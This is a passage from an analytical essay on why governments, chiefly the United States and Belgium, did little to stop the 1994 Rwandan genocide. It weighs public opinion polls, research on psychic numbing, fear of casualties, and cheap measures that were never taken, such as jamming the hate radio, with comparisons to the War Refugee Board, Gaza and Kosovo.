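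The White House's silence on Rwanda also helped to keep public demand for action low. Power notes that editorial writers tend to argue for options that someone in government is already considering, and that officials take courage from editorials. Lake complained that the phones were not ringing, but a presidential address on the killings might well have prompted people to call. According to Power, Susan Rice, then a junior White House official, asked in late April how the November elections would go if the government used the word "genocide" and then seemed to do nothing. Rice does not remember saying this. If she did, at least one official suspected that the public would mind once it knew, and saw this as a reason to be careful with the word.

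The killing in Rwanda was also too fast for a mass movement to form. Most of the victims were dead within four weeks, while American protest over Bosnia had more than three years to grow. A constituency can therefore help in a fast genocide only if it already exists. The Darfur campaign of the 2000s was partly an attempt to create one.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys mostly show that the public cares about foreign victims. Kreps and Maxey (2018), in *Mechanisms of Morality*, asked American adults about hypothetical military operations. Some people read about an operation to protect civilians from their own government, others about one to stop an aggressive state. About 80 per cent supported the humanitarian operation and just over half supported the other, according to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, a peace research group. The belief that the United States had a moral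 obligation to intervene accounted for more of the support than beliefs about likely casualties, financial cost, allies or strategic consequences.

Kreps and Maxey report that the gap in support depended on party. Republicans supported using force at high rates, whether against an aggressor or to protect civilians, so a humanitarian purpose could add little. Democrats were wary of using force against an aggressor but much more willing to use it to protect civilians.

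A newer poll asked about genocide directly. Verasight's *Nearly eight-in-ten Americans say the U.S. should act against genocide* (2025) reports the answers of 1,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points:

| What should the United States do during a genocide? | Share |
|---|---|
| Use all necessary means to stop it | 28% |
| Intervene in some limited way | 26% |
| Use all non-military means | 25% |
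| Condemn it but not intervene | 11% |
| Nothing | 10% |

Europeans give similar answers. In *What Drives Support for Armed Humanitarian Intervention?*, Mazepus, Aloyo and Kubalová (2024) surveyed 1,606 Dutch citizens about a foreign country where mass atrocities were under way. They varied whether the UN Security Council had authorised an intervention and whether the chance of protecting large numbers of civilians was 20 per cent, 80 per cent or uncertain. Both factors had small effects. Authorisation raised support by 0.3 of a standard deviation compared with an illegal intervention, and a high chance of success raised it by 0.2 compared with a low one. On average, people still favoured intervening when it was illegal and would probably fail. Support is weaker worldwide. In a survey of 26 countries, 54.7 per cent accepted military intervention against massive human rights violations.

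Americans' support for intervention is conditional. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, asked 3,360 Americans to judge ten versions of a plan to rescue a minority from ethnic cleansing in an invented country called Esor. The minority's consent raised support about as much as a better chance of success did, and it still mattered when the operation was expected to cost nothing. Large numbers of expected civilian deaths lowered support by more than consent raised it. Americans are more willing to use force when their own country's interests are at stake. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs cites research by Bruce Jentleson on eight cases from the 1980s, in which threats to the United States or its allies drew the most support for force, followed by humanitarian missions and then attempts to change another country's government.

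None of this shows that voters will reward a leader for acting. People can support action in a survey without giving anything up. Pollsters also tend to present as settled the points that politicians dispute in a real crisis, including whether the killing is genocide. In an election, a voter has only one vote with which to express a view on dozens of issues. In exit polls at the 2024 US presidential election, only about 4 per cent of voters chose foreign policy as the issue that mattered most, although the war in Gaza had been in the news for over a year.

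Suppose that 80 out of 100 voters want their government to send troops to stop a genocide, but only two of them would change their vote if it didn't. Of the 20 who are opposed, five would change theirs if the mission failed. A leader would lose five votes by sending troops and failing but two by staying out, so staying out is safer even though most voters want intervention. A constituency in Power's sense consists of the people who would change their vote, give money or call politicians' offices over the issue, and general approval of intervention is a poor measure of how many there are.

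The surveys still weaken the common excuse that the public would not accept action. If 79 per cent of Americans think their country must do something beyond condemning a genocide, voters are unlikely to object in principle to a president jamming a radio station or admitting refugees from the killing. Public opinion probably allowed such limited measures in 1994, though it didn't force anyone to take them.

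### The campaign before the War Refugee Board

American opinion was unwelcoming to refugees in the years before the Holocaust. In January 1939, two months after Nazi mobs had burned synagogues across Germany, 61 per cent of Americans told Gallup they opposed admitting 10,000 refugee children, most of them Jewish. But a determined minority later helped push the Roosevelt administration to create a rescue agency.

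After the Allied declaration of December 1942, the main American Jewish organisations held rallies and lobbied officials for rescue. A smaller, louder group formed around Peter Bergson, a young activist from Palestine. It bought full-page newspaper advertisements and staged a pageant about the murdered Jews that drew about 40,000 people to Madison Square Garden in one night. In October 1943 it helped bring some 400 Orthodox rabbis to Washington, where Roosevelt avoided meeting them. A month later Bergson's allies introduced a resolution in both houses of Congress urging the president to set up a commission to save the surviving Jews.

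Breckinridge Long, the State Department official in charge of visas, tried to stop the resolution. He told a House committee that the United States had taken in about 580,000 refugees since 1933. When his testimony became public in December, critics showed that the true figure was far lower. Meanwhile, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the resolution.

Inside the government, a few young Treasury lawyers had discovered that State Department officials had held up money meant for rescue and tried to stop reports of the murders from reaching the United States. In January 1944 they wrote a memorandum titled "Report to the Secretary on the Acquiescence of This Government in the Murder of the Jews". Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, took a milder version to Roosevelt on 16 January. He had warned his colleagues that Congress would act if the president did not move quickly. Six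 days later, at the start of an election year, Roosevelt created the War Refugee Board.

Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the War Refugee Board. David Wyman emphasised Bergson's campaign as well as the Treasury lawyers, while Rebecca Erbelding gives most of the credit to the Treasury. Both may have mattered, since the Treasury lawyers gave Morgenthau a scandal to report, and the pending resolution that Bergson's campaign had pushed for in Congress made it urgent.

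The Board relied mainly on inexpensive methods, and private Jewish organisations paid for most of its work. It licensed the transfer of money into occupied Europe, where people used it to hide Jews, forge papers and bribe officials. It also pressed neutral countries to let refugees in and broadcast threats of punishment to Germany's allies. When the Germans began deporting Hungary's Jews in 1944, the Board asked neutral governments to send more diplomats to Budapest. Sweden sent Raoul Wallenberg, who issued protective papers to thousands of people, partly with the Board's money. The United States took in only 982 refugees through the Board and housed them in a disused army camp in Oswego, New York.

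Estimates of how many people the Board helped to save range from tens of thousands to Wyman's figure of about 200,000. The higher estimates include many Jews in Budapest whom neutral diplomats, local rescuers and the Hungarian government's decision to stop the deportations also helped to save. John Pehle, the Board's first director, later described its work as late and little. The Germans and their helpers had murdered more than four-fifths of their eventual Jewish victims before the Board existed.

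This case gives the constituency argument some support, but the effect of political pressure is hard to separate from other causes. The genocide had been known about for over a year, so new information about it cannot explain the change. The Treasury's discovery, pressure from Congress and the approaching election coincided, and by 1944 the Allies were also winning the war. The pressure produced only measures that demanded little. In the same weeks, the War Department decided not to use combat forces to rescue victims unless the rescue was a direct result of ordinary military operations.

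### Protest over Gaza

Since October 2023, several Western governments have faced protests larger than any over Rwanda. On 7 October that year, attackers led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. By the ceasefire in October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinians killed in the war that followed. The ministry does not distinguish fighters from civilians.

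On 16 September 2025 a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, all except the forcible transfer of children, and inferred intent from the statements of Israeli leaders and the conduct of Israeli forces. Israel rejected the report as distorted and false, and says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people. The commission is not a court. South Africa has sued Israel for genocide at the International Court of Justice, which ordered Israel in January 2024 to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts but has not yet ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.

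The constituency argument does not depend on that ruling. Protesters believed a genocide was under way and demanded that their governments act, so the case shows what such a demand can achieve. The table lists some of the main policy changes up to the end of 2025.

| Government | What it changed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licences in September 2024; recognised a Palestinian state a year later | Most parts for the F-35 fighter programme remained exempt |
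| Germany | Stopped approving exports of arms that Israel could use in Gaza in August 2025 | Lifted the restriction in November, after the ceasefire |
| Spain | Put an arms embargo into law in autumn 2025 | Ministers can grant exceptions in the national interest |
| European Union | The Commission proposed suspending trade concessions in September 2025 | Member states did not adopt the proposal before the ceasefire |
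| United States | Held back a shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024 | Other deliveries continued, and President Trump released the 2,000-pound bombs in January 2025 |

Most of these changes came late, and some followed events in Gaza more closely than marches at home. Germany acted on the day Israel's cabinet approved a plan to capture Gaza City, after a summer of pictures of starving children. The pictures, the protests and the advice of government lawyers all added to the pressure to act, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

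The United States had the most influence over Israel and changed the least, even though most Americans disapproved of the war. In July 2025 Gallup found that 60 per cent disapproved of Israel's military action in Gaza and 32 per cent approved, but among Republicans 71 per cent approved. The national average is of little use here, because a leader has most to fear from his own supporters and from voters he might still win. Trump, a Republican president, may have stood to lose more support than he gained by putting pressure on Israel.

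President Biden had more to lose, because in February 2024 more than 100,000 people voted "uncommitted" in the Democratic primary in Michigan, a state he needed to win. Many of them were protesting over Gaza. He still continued most arms deliveries. Supporters of Israel were also an organised constituency, and Biden valued the alliance for its own sake. Pressure can take longer to move a party than a president, though. By July 2025 more than half of the Democrats in the Senate were voting to block a sale of rifles to Israel, but the motion failed by 70 votes to 27.

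Gaza and Bosnia count against the strongest version of Power's claim, that politics at home is all that matters. Large constituencies demanded action in both cases, but governments resisted for years the measures that would have required the greatest sacrifice from them. Protesters more easily won measures that required little sacrifice.

### Why large numbers of dead move people so little

Most people say they want their government to act against genocide, but few press it to. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) attributes this to "psychic numbing". He argues that people need to feel something before they act, and that statistics about mass death arouse very little feeling. There are two versions of this idea, and they make different predictions.

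In the milder version, concern grows with the number of victims, but ever more slowly. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites an experiment in which the perceived size of a war's death toll rose in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. At that rate, ten times as many deaths seem only about twice as bad. In the decision inequality, the weight w of each life would fall to about a fifth of what it was if the number of lives at stake rose tenfold. The effect almost vanished when the researchers gave the same deaths as a daily figure.

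In the stronger version, which Slovic calls the collapse of compassion, concern falls as the number of deaths rises. Slovic thinks this version fits the neglect of genocide better, because under the milder one people would still react strongly to the first deaths and go on caring.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested the milder version with stories about Rwandan refugees dying of cholera in Zaire. In one experiment, 54 students imagined they were officials of a small country and rated aid programmes against projects for jobs or roads. One programme would save 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000, and another would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. The students never saw these two side by side. On a scale from −6 to 6, the programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20.

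In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. They agreed to send it to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time. These figures exclude students who wrongly thought that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They reproduced the result with the planes twice. With the aid programmes, they found the opposite of the original result three times, as people preferred to save lives in the larger camp. A preference for saving a high proportion of those at risk therefore seems to exist in some settings and to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

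The best-known evidence for the stronger version comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). People who had just earned money in another experiment could donate up to $5 of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. The statistics seemed to reduce the sympathy that Rokia's story had aroused. Psychologists call the extra generosity towards one known person the identified-victim effect.

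This finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier, Wong and Feldman in 2024, and records it as failed. The identified-victim effect accounted for .000 of the variation in people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same researchers also reanalysed 22 earlier experiments. When they corrected for the tendency to publish only positive results, the average correlation fell to 0.002, which is practically zero.

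The Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov provided a second line of evidence. They asked people to help pay for a treatment costing 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. In the experiment that Slovic reports, people gave far more for a single child than for all eight. But when Kogut and Ritov had others compare the options directly, by choosing between one of the children and the remaining seven, 69 per cent chose the seven.

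In 2019 another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans and analyzed the answers of 1,835. People said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. They offered about $3 whether the story was about one child or eight, and whether or not it included names and a photograph. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since many people offered the full amount. But the team found no sign that people would give more to a single named child, in a sample more than fifteen times as large as the original.

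The failed replications weaken the case for the collapse of compassion, but they do much less to weaken the simpler claim that concern grows more slowly than the number of victims. People in the 2019 experiment offered no more to save eight children than to save one. If voters and ministers react in the same way, w falls as the number of victims rises, even without any special effect of names and faces. But a cabinet decision is very different from a $5 donation, and officials usually work from memos that compare options, which is when people seem to take numbers into account best.

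Numbing also cannot explain why some disasters get so much more attention than others. The tsunami of December 2004 killed well over 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean, and private donors gave more than $1 billion, as Slovic notes. More people died in Rwanda than in Bosnia, but both death tolls were too large to picture, so numbing should have dulled the response to each. Who the victims are seems to matter more. In the 2019 experiment, people gave somewhat less to children described as Russian than to those described as American. In other experiments, American conservatives were more willing to intervene when Muslims were killing Christians than when Christians were killing Muslims, and liberals were more willing when whites were persecuting blacks than the reverse. The severity of the persecution made comparatively little difference.

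Clinton's search for the Rwandan activist Monique Mujawamariya is a very good example of numbing. On 8 April 1994 *The Washington Post* printed a letter in which Des Forges said she believed Mujawamariya was dead. Clinton repeatedly asked about Mujawamariya, and his staff spent a great deal of time looking for her. One official told Power that "sometimes it felt as though she was the only Rwandan in danger". She had hidden in the rafters of her house and later bribed her way to safety. After she was out, Clinton apparently lost personal interest in Rwanda.

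The story fits the identified-victim effect, but it fits other explanations just as well. Clinton had met Mujawamariya and admired her courage, and a search for one person takes few resources and ends when somebody finds her. Personal acquaintance also seems to have moved other American officials. Prudence Bushnell, who had met Rwandan leaders in Kigali two weeks before the genocide, set her alarm for 2 a.m. to phone their army chief and warn him that he would be held to account. Bob Dole had seen Serbian police attack a crowd of Albanians in Kosovo years before he took up the cause of Bosnia's Muslims. He had no such memory of Rwanda, and Power judged that he got Rwanda completely wrong.

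## Did fear of casualties hold governments back?

Senator Bob Dole saw no American interest in Rwanda. On 10 April 1994, with the last Americans evacuated, he said that as far as he was concerned this "ought to be the end of it". Hardly anyone in Congress disagreed in public. Many members remembered that American soldiers had died in Somalia six months earlier, on a mission that had begun as famine relief.

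If governments did so little because they feared such losses (r in the decision inequality), they should have accepted the measures that put none of their soldiers in danger.

### Mogadishu and the new rules on peacekeeping

On 3 October 1993 American special forces tried to capture several aides of the warlord Mohamed Farah Aideed in Mogadishu, the Somali capital. His militia killed 18 Americans and wounded 73, and Somali television showed a crowd dragging a dead soldier through the street. Clinton soon announced that all US forces in Somalia would be home within six months. According to Power, Pentagon leaders concluded that neither the White House nor Congress would keep supporting a peacekeeping mission in Africa once it went wrong.

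Two days after the battle, the United States voted to create UNAMIR but made clear it would not consider sending its own troops. Meanwhile Richard Clarke, who handled peacekeeping at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, was drafting stricter rules for all such missions. The White House published them on 3 May 1994, in the fourth week of the genocide, as Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25). Officials had to weigh seven factors before voting for a UN mission of foreign soldiers, six more if Americans were to take part, and another three if those Americans were likely to fight. The factors included whether American interests were at stake, whether there was a working ceasefire and how the mission would end. David Obey, a Democratic congressman, described the checklist as an answer to the American wish for "zero degree of involvement, and zero degree of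 risk".

The strict American rules on peacekeeping were drafted before the deaths in Mogadishu, which are often said to have produced them and so led to the inaction over Rwanda. The Wilson Center's *PDD-25 and the Genocide in Rwanda* compares the final directive with a draft from September 1993, several weeks before the battle, and finds the strict criteria in both. American officials had even used an early version in July to assess a possible mission to Rwanda. Money was one of their worries. In a memo of 2 August, *Five Imminent New U.N. Peacekeeping Operations* (1993), National Security Council staff told Anthony Lake that the United States had some interest in resolving all five conflicts, including Rwanda's, but "we do not have the funds to pay for them". On 29 September, according to the History News Network's *Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation*, Clarke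 hinted that the United States might use Rwanda to prove it could say no. The United States voted for the mission mainly because France agreed in return to keep its troops in Somalia.

So the Somali deaths did not create the policy. But the Wilson Center's article goes too far in concluding that there was no link between Somalia and the inaction over Rwanda. A government can write strict criteria because of cost and then apply them more strictly because its soldiers have just been killed. Officials who worked on Rwanda described their own thinking this way. One told Power that when the first reports of dead peacekeepers came in from Kigali, it was clear that this was "Somalia redux".

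### The killing of the Belgians

In January, Dallaire's informant, Turatsinze, warned of a plan to drive Belgium out of Rwanda by killing Belgian peacekeepers. On 7 April, Rwandan soldiers seized ten Belgian and five Ghanaian peacekeepers at the prime minister's house. They led the Ghanaians to safety and killed the Belgians.

The soldiers may also have acted out of anger over a rumour that Belgians had helped to shoot down the president's plane. But their choice of victims and their later behaviour fit the plan that Turatsinze described. Human Rights Watch counted only two other peacekeeper deaths after the ten Belgians, and apparently nobody had singled those two out. With the Belgians gone, the government carrying out the genocide had little reason to drive away the remaining peacekeepers, because they did not interfere with most of the killing and their presence lent the government some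 legitimacy.

At the École Technique Officielle, a school in Kigali, about 90 Belgian peacekeepers were guarding some 2,000 people. In *Rwanda 1994*, Tripodi (2025) describes militiamen firing in the soldiers' direction, probably to see how they would react. The Belgians did not fire back. On 11 April their commanders called them away to help evacuate foreigners, and within hours the militia killed most of the people the soldiers had been guarding.

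The Belgian cabinet decided on 8 April that its soldiers would stay only if UNAMIR received a stronger mandate and reinforcements from another country. Belgian diplomats already knew that powerful members of the Security Council would refuse the mandate. On 10 April the cabinet decided to withdraw the soldiers, and two days later it told UN Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali. The Belgian contingent was the best trained and equipped in the force. Dallaire had expected the former colonial power to stay even if it took casualties, and told Power that he was "truly stunned".

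Up to this point fear of casualties explains Belgian policy well. The killers had singled out Belgians, so a Belgian soldier in Kigali was in more danger than a Ghanaian one. But fear doesn't explain why Belgium then wanted everyone else to leave too, since the departure of the Ghanaians would not have made any Belgian safer. Belgium did not want to be seen leaving alone, so Willy Claes, the foreign minister, asked the State Department for "cover". His diplomats then campaigned for a full withdrawal, and one of them camped outside the door of the Security Council to catch members as they passed.

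Belgian ministers also said that the public was too shaken for the troops to stay. Human Rights Watch cites two polls that only partly support this claim. In one, 48 per cent of Belgians favoured keeping the troops in Rwanda and even sending more if necessary, and 40 per cent thought the stakes justified further Belgian deaths. In the other, which covered only Flemish speakers, 55 per cent wanted peacekeepers to protect Rwandans, but 80 per cent opposed sending more Belgians to do it. These opinions would have made it hard for the cabinet to send more troops, but they do not show an overwhelming public demand to withdraw.

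Governments were also willing to risk soldiers in Kigali to evacuate foreigners. In the same week, about 900 French and Belgian troops flew into the city's airport and, with some Italian troops, helped evacuate around 4,000 foreigners, few of whom had been threatened. UN headquarters told Dallaire that he could exceed his mandate if this was essential for evacuating foreigners, but that he could fight only in self-defence. Protecting Tutsi would have been more dangerous than a short airlift that the killers had no wish to stop, but governments still accepted the danger of Kigali when the people at risk were Europeans. This suggests that the low weight governments placed on Rwandan lives (w) mattered as well as the danger to soldiers.

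### Why Washington opposed other countries' troops

Sources disagree about whether the Belgian deaths changed American policy. Fisher (2015) writes in *Rwanda Peacekeeping Force Commander Roméo Dallaire The Living Hell That Surrounds Us* that the United States decided on a UN withdrawal before the Belgians died. Human Rights Watch says the United States was ready for a total withdrawal at midnight on 7 April, some hours after the deaths but while Belgium was still asking for a stronger mandate. At a 2014 conference whose transcript the US Holocaust Memorial Museum published, a speaker said the shift came a few days later, in response to Belgium's own plans to leave, and that the United States had made no firm decision by 14 April. The United States had considered withdrawal as early as February, so the deaths probably strengthened an existing inclination to withdraw.

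On 15 April Secretary of State Christopher cabled Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, instructing her to demand the "full, orderly withdrawal" of UNAMIR and oppose any effort to keep part of it in Rwanda. He wrote that he had considered the humanitarian reasons for staying and found them insufficient. He thought the Security Council was obliged not to leave peacekeepers in an untenable position. Clarke had shaped the text of the cable, which Lake never saw.

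Rwanda's ambassador sat in the Council and reported the debate to his government. Ferroggiaro and Human Rights Watch both point out that the government's leaders met on 16 April and decided to extend the killing to the parts of the country that had resisted it. The American position had removed one reason for caution, though the timing does not prove that it caused the decision.

Although no Americans were serving in UNAMIR, fear for American soldiers was a reason the Pentagon wanted it withdrawn. In June 1993 Aideed's men had killed two dozen Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia, and American troops had got into trouble coming to the aid of that UN mission. Officials expected that in Rwanda, too, a small foreign force would run into difficulties, everyone would look to the United States for help, and Americans would die rescuing it.

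The decision inequality can illustrate this. With q at 0.8 and w at 0.001, as in the earlier example, the left side is 8 if reinforcements from other countries would save 10,000 people. No Americans would be sent, but if officials see a one-in-four chance that the force will need rescuing, and expect to lose 40 Americans in the attempt, r is 10 rather than zero. The government then opposes the reinforcements. By the same reasoning, the government faces the least risk when no peacekeepers are left to rescue.

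This argument is weak because it assumes that the United States would have had to mount the rescue. It could have told the countries that offered troops that it would not do so, and it could have lowered the chance of a disaster by equipping the force properly. Instead it treated UNAMIR's weakness as a reason to remove the force. The United States also paid almost a third of the cost of UN peacekeeping, which gave it a financial reason to keep any mission small.

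The peacekeepers were in real danger. On 17 April Dallaire cabled New York that keeping his force as it was would be "dangerously casualty-causing". He wanted either the means and authority to intervene or a smaller force. Three days later he added that it would be unethical to leave without a last determined attempt at a ceasefire and a relief operation. He later complained to Human Rights Watch that UN operations in Rwanda began with an assessment of risk, and that "if there was risk, the objective was forgotten".

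Some African governments opposed a full withdrawal, and so did Albright. On 21 April the National Security Council staff gave way and accepted a small remaining force. That day Susan Rice, Clarke's deputy, wrote in her meeting notes, "How do we protect people if forces are withdrawn?" The National Security Archive's *22 Years Later US Still Classifying Bombshell Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (2016) published the notes. The Security Council then voted to cut UNAMIR to 270. Dallaire interpreted the order loosely and kept about 500.

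The same caution led the Americans to prefer, in May, protected zones on Rwanda's borders. Dallaire wanted to fly some 5,000 soldiers into Kigali and have them spread out to the places where people were hiding. Under the border plan, American pilots could deliver the troops without entering Rwanda, but the people in greatest danger would have had to get through the killers' roadblocks to reach the zones. Dallaire thought the Americans wanted "to put on a show at no risk". Clarke still defends the plan as the only one that could have attracted troops quickly.

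### Do voters really refuse to accept deaths?

American leaders in the 1990s generally believed that the public would abandon any mission once soldiers began to die. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi tested this belief with a survey in 1998 and 1999. They asked military officers, civilian leaders and ordinary Americans to name the highest number of American military deaths they would accept for the success of three imaginary missions. They published the averages in a *Washington Post* article, *How Many Deaths Are Acceptable?* (Feaver and Gelpi, 1999).

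| Mission | Military officers | Civilian leaders | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against China | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

For Taiwan, the average number of deaths considered acceptable hardly differs between the groups. For Congo, the mission most like an intervention in Rwanda, the public's average is 24 times the officers' and 14 times the civilian leaders'. In an interview for NPR's *Military Disconnect* (2003), Feaver and Gelpi drew the same contrast between the public on one side and most military leaders and members of Congress on the other.

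The average can be high even when most people would accept very few deaths. If 93 people out of 100 accept none and seven accept 100,000, the average is 7,000. The question also reminded people of the death tolls in earlier American wars, which may have raised their answers. And it was about deaths in a mission that achieves its goal, whereas a president has to decide before anyone knows whether it will.

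Other researchers are less optimistic that the public would accept casualties. Mueller (2000) cites a 1988 poll in which 86 per cent of Americans called the number of American lives that might be lost a "very important" factor in deciding whether to use force. In earlier work on Korea and Vietnam, he found that support for each war fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. If that pattern holds, the first deaths do the most political damage, so a leader would have good reason to fear even a small number.

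Feaver, Gelpi and a third political scientist, Jason Reifler, later revised this account using data from the Iraq war. They compared military deaths with President George W. Bush's approval ratings from March 2003 to October 2004 and found that the deaths lowered his approval in some phases of the war but not in others. They concluded that people tolerate losses when they expect to win. The political scientist Louis Klarevas disputed this reading of the polls in an exchange of letters with Gelpi and Reifler, *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006). Presidential approval is a rough measure of support for a war, since people also judge a president on other issues.

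If expected success is what matters, Somalia was a misleading precedent. The 18 American soldiers killed there died on a mission whose purpose had shifted from feeding people to hunting a warlord. The sociologist James Burk found in a 1999 study of the polls that public support for the mission had already fallen a long way before the battle. Clinton might have kept public support for a mission in Rwanda with a clear aim and a good chance of success. But nobody could promise him such a mission in April 1994, and a failed one with American dead would have hurt him under almost any theory of how casualties affect public support.

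The surveys therefore weaken the excuse that voters would not have allowed any losses. Leaders may still have sincerely believed this, and a mistaken belief about voters can guide policy as well as a correct one. They may also have been more concerned about Congress than the public. After Mogadishu, the pressure on Clinton to withdraw came mainly from Republicans in Congress.

### Kosovo, a war fought to avoid losses

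Five years after the genocide in Rwanda, Clinton used force with almost no risk to American soldiers. Yugoslav and Serbian forces were attacking Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. When NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999, Clinton said publicly that he did not intend to send troops to Kosovo to fight a war. In the first weeks, NATO's aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many anti-aircraft weapons. The US Army sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but never used them in combat, because commanders thought the likely losses were too high.

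No NATO soldier died in combat during the 78 days of bombing, though two American pilots were killed when their Apache crashed in training. The people NATO was trying to protect faced more danger. Serbian and Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo and killed thousands, mostly after the bombing had begun. High-flying aircraft could do little to stop small groups of men going from house to house. On 14 April, NATO pilots mistook a column of refugees for a military convoy and killed about 70 people. But in June Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, gave in, and most of the refugees went home that summer.

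No international court has found that the crimes in Kosovo were genocide, and NATO had interests in the Balkans that it lacked in Rwanda. NATO's air campaign still shows that a government afraid of casualties can intervene if it has a method that puts few of its own soldiers at risk. But that fear can determine which method it uses, and high-flying aircraft protected fewer people than soldiers on the ground might have.

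### The measures that put hardly anyone at risk

In 1994 the United States and other governments also had options that required no combat troops.

Jamming the hate radio is the best documented proposal. Radio Mille Collines was broadcasting the names and addresses of victims. Tony Marley, a military adviser at the State Department, suggested that the United States could destroy the station's antenna, broadcast counter-messages or jam its signal from an aircraft. Lake raised the matter with the Defense Secretary at the end of April. Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, gave the reasons for refusing in a memo of 5 May. International broadcasting law complicated jamming, and mountains would weaken the signal. The only suitable aircraft, called Commando Solo, cost about $8,500 per flight hour and needed fairly safe airspace because it could hardly defend itself. Wisner thought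 it wiser to use aircraft for food relief. State Department lawyers also objected, citing the American commitment to free speech. When Prudence Bushnell raised the idea again, a Pentagon official told her that "radios don't kill people. People kill people!"

The worry about the aircraft was reasonable, since someone had shot down the president's plane over Kigali a month earlier. The expense was a weaker objection. At $8,500 an hour, sixty days of continuous flying would have cost about $12 million. If the government would spend $4 million to save one American, the flights would have added 3 to the right side of the decision inequality. Leaving aside the risk to the crew, a government that was sure of the genocide and valued a Rwandan life at a hundredth of an American one should have paid for the flights if it expected them to save more than 300 people.

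The American delay in supplying armoured vehicles shows neglect more than refusal. On 19 May the UN asked the United States for fifty of them to protect the new peacekeeping force in Rwanda. No American would have had to drive them there. Washington agreed on 31 May to send them from Germany to Uganda, but officials then argued about whether they should have wheels or tracks, whether the UN would buy or lease them, and who would pay for transport, for which the Pentagon wanted $15 million. The vehicles started their journey on 19 June, without radios or heavy machine guns. The next day Dallaire cabled New York that all eight of his own armoured vehicles had broken down and that he had had no fuel for three days. The American vehicles arrived after the genocide was over.

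Governments also missed an opportunity to act against Rwanda's envoy on the Security Council. He kept his seat throughout the genocide, and according to Power, no UN member ever suggested expelling him. Claes later said that Boutros-Ghali had let the envoy stay for legal reasons. Expelling a country from the UN is slow because the General Assembly has to vote on a recommendation from the Council, but any Council member could have challenged the envoy's credentials at once. That would have required very little and put no soldier in danger.

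Governments also offered very little asylum. Belgium and Switzerland brought out several hundred Rwandans who were in danger. France evacuated about 400, nearly all of them close to the late president's circle. The United States took nobody. About 300 people had sought refuge at the residence of the American ambassador, David Rawson, who told them he was leaving and they would have to decide for themselves what to do. Rawson later said that getting Tutsi past the roadblocks would have been impossible. That may have been true for many, but a Belgian lieutenant named DeCuyper got a convoy of Rwandans through on 11 April by confronting the soldiers who had stopped it. Thirty-five of the American embassy's local employees died in the genocide.

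When r and o are both close to zero, a government that refuses a measure must have judged the left side of the inequality to be close to zero or below it. By May, q was high, so the left side could have been that low only if officials expected the measure to save hardly anyone, gave Rwandan lives almost no weight, or thought voters would punish them for acting. The last explanation is unlikely for an aircraft or a challenge to an envoy's credentials, which few voters would have noticed.

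Officials reply that s was low. Wisner said afterwards that jamming would have taken weeks to arrange and would not have solved the fundamental problem, which needed a military solution. Many Pentagon officials who worked on Rwanda thought the same of all such technical measures. Whether jamming would have saved many lives is uncertain, and removing an envoy might have saved none. But Wisner was asking whether the measure would solve the problem, and a far smaller benefit could have justified spending $12 million. Power similarly objects that officials had already ruled out a military solution, yet used the need for one as a reason not to try anything less.

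Fear of casualties could also explain why governments avoided even harmless measures, if they thought any small step might lead to a larger one that put soldiers at risk. Pentagon officials plainly thought this way. In a discussion paper of 1 May, one of them wanted the United States to say it supported "political efforts", rather than "attempts", to reach a ceasefire, in case the word "attempts" committed it to sending troops. The fear was sincere, but it can't explain much about measures that had no obvious next step, such as challenging an envoy's credentials or giving a refugee a visa, because neither commits a government to sending anyone.

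Doubt that action would work is also a poor explanation for the lack of asylum, because people who have left the country are out of the killers' reach. Dallaire's peacekeepers once flew a group of Rwandans to Nairobi. Kenya, an ally of the Rwandan government, refused to admit anyone without a guarantee that another country would take them. Two or three passengers slipped away while the plane stood in a hangar, and the Kenyan authorities sent the others back to Kigali. We don't know whether any Western government heard of the flight in time to help. A standing offer of asylum would have covered the passengers, but no member of the Security Council had made one.

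## Did governments put other interests first?

A public condemnation endangers no soldiers, but it can damage relations with a government whose help is needed if that government is doing the killing. Leaders may also hold back because exporters at home would lose a market, or because they have already committed their own time and their institution's reputation elsewhere. All these losses belong under o in the decision inequality. It is easier to allege that they drove a decision than to prove it, since few leaders announce that they have put an ally or a grain sale ahead of thousands of lives. The American papers on Pakistan in 1971 record this kind of reasoning unusually openly.

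### Pakistan and the road to Beijing

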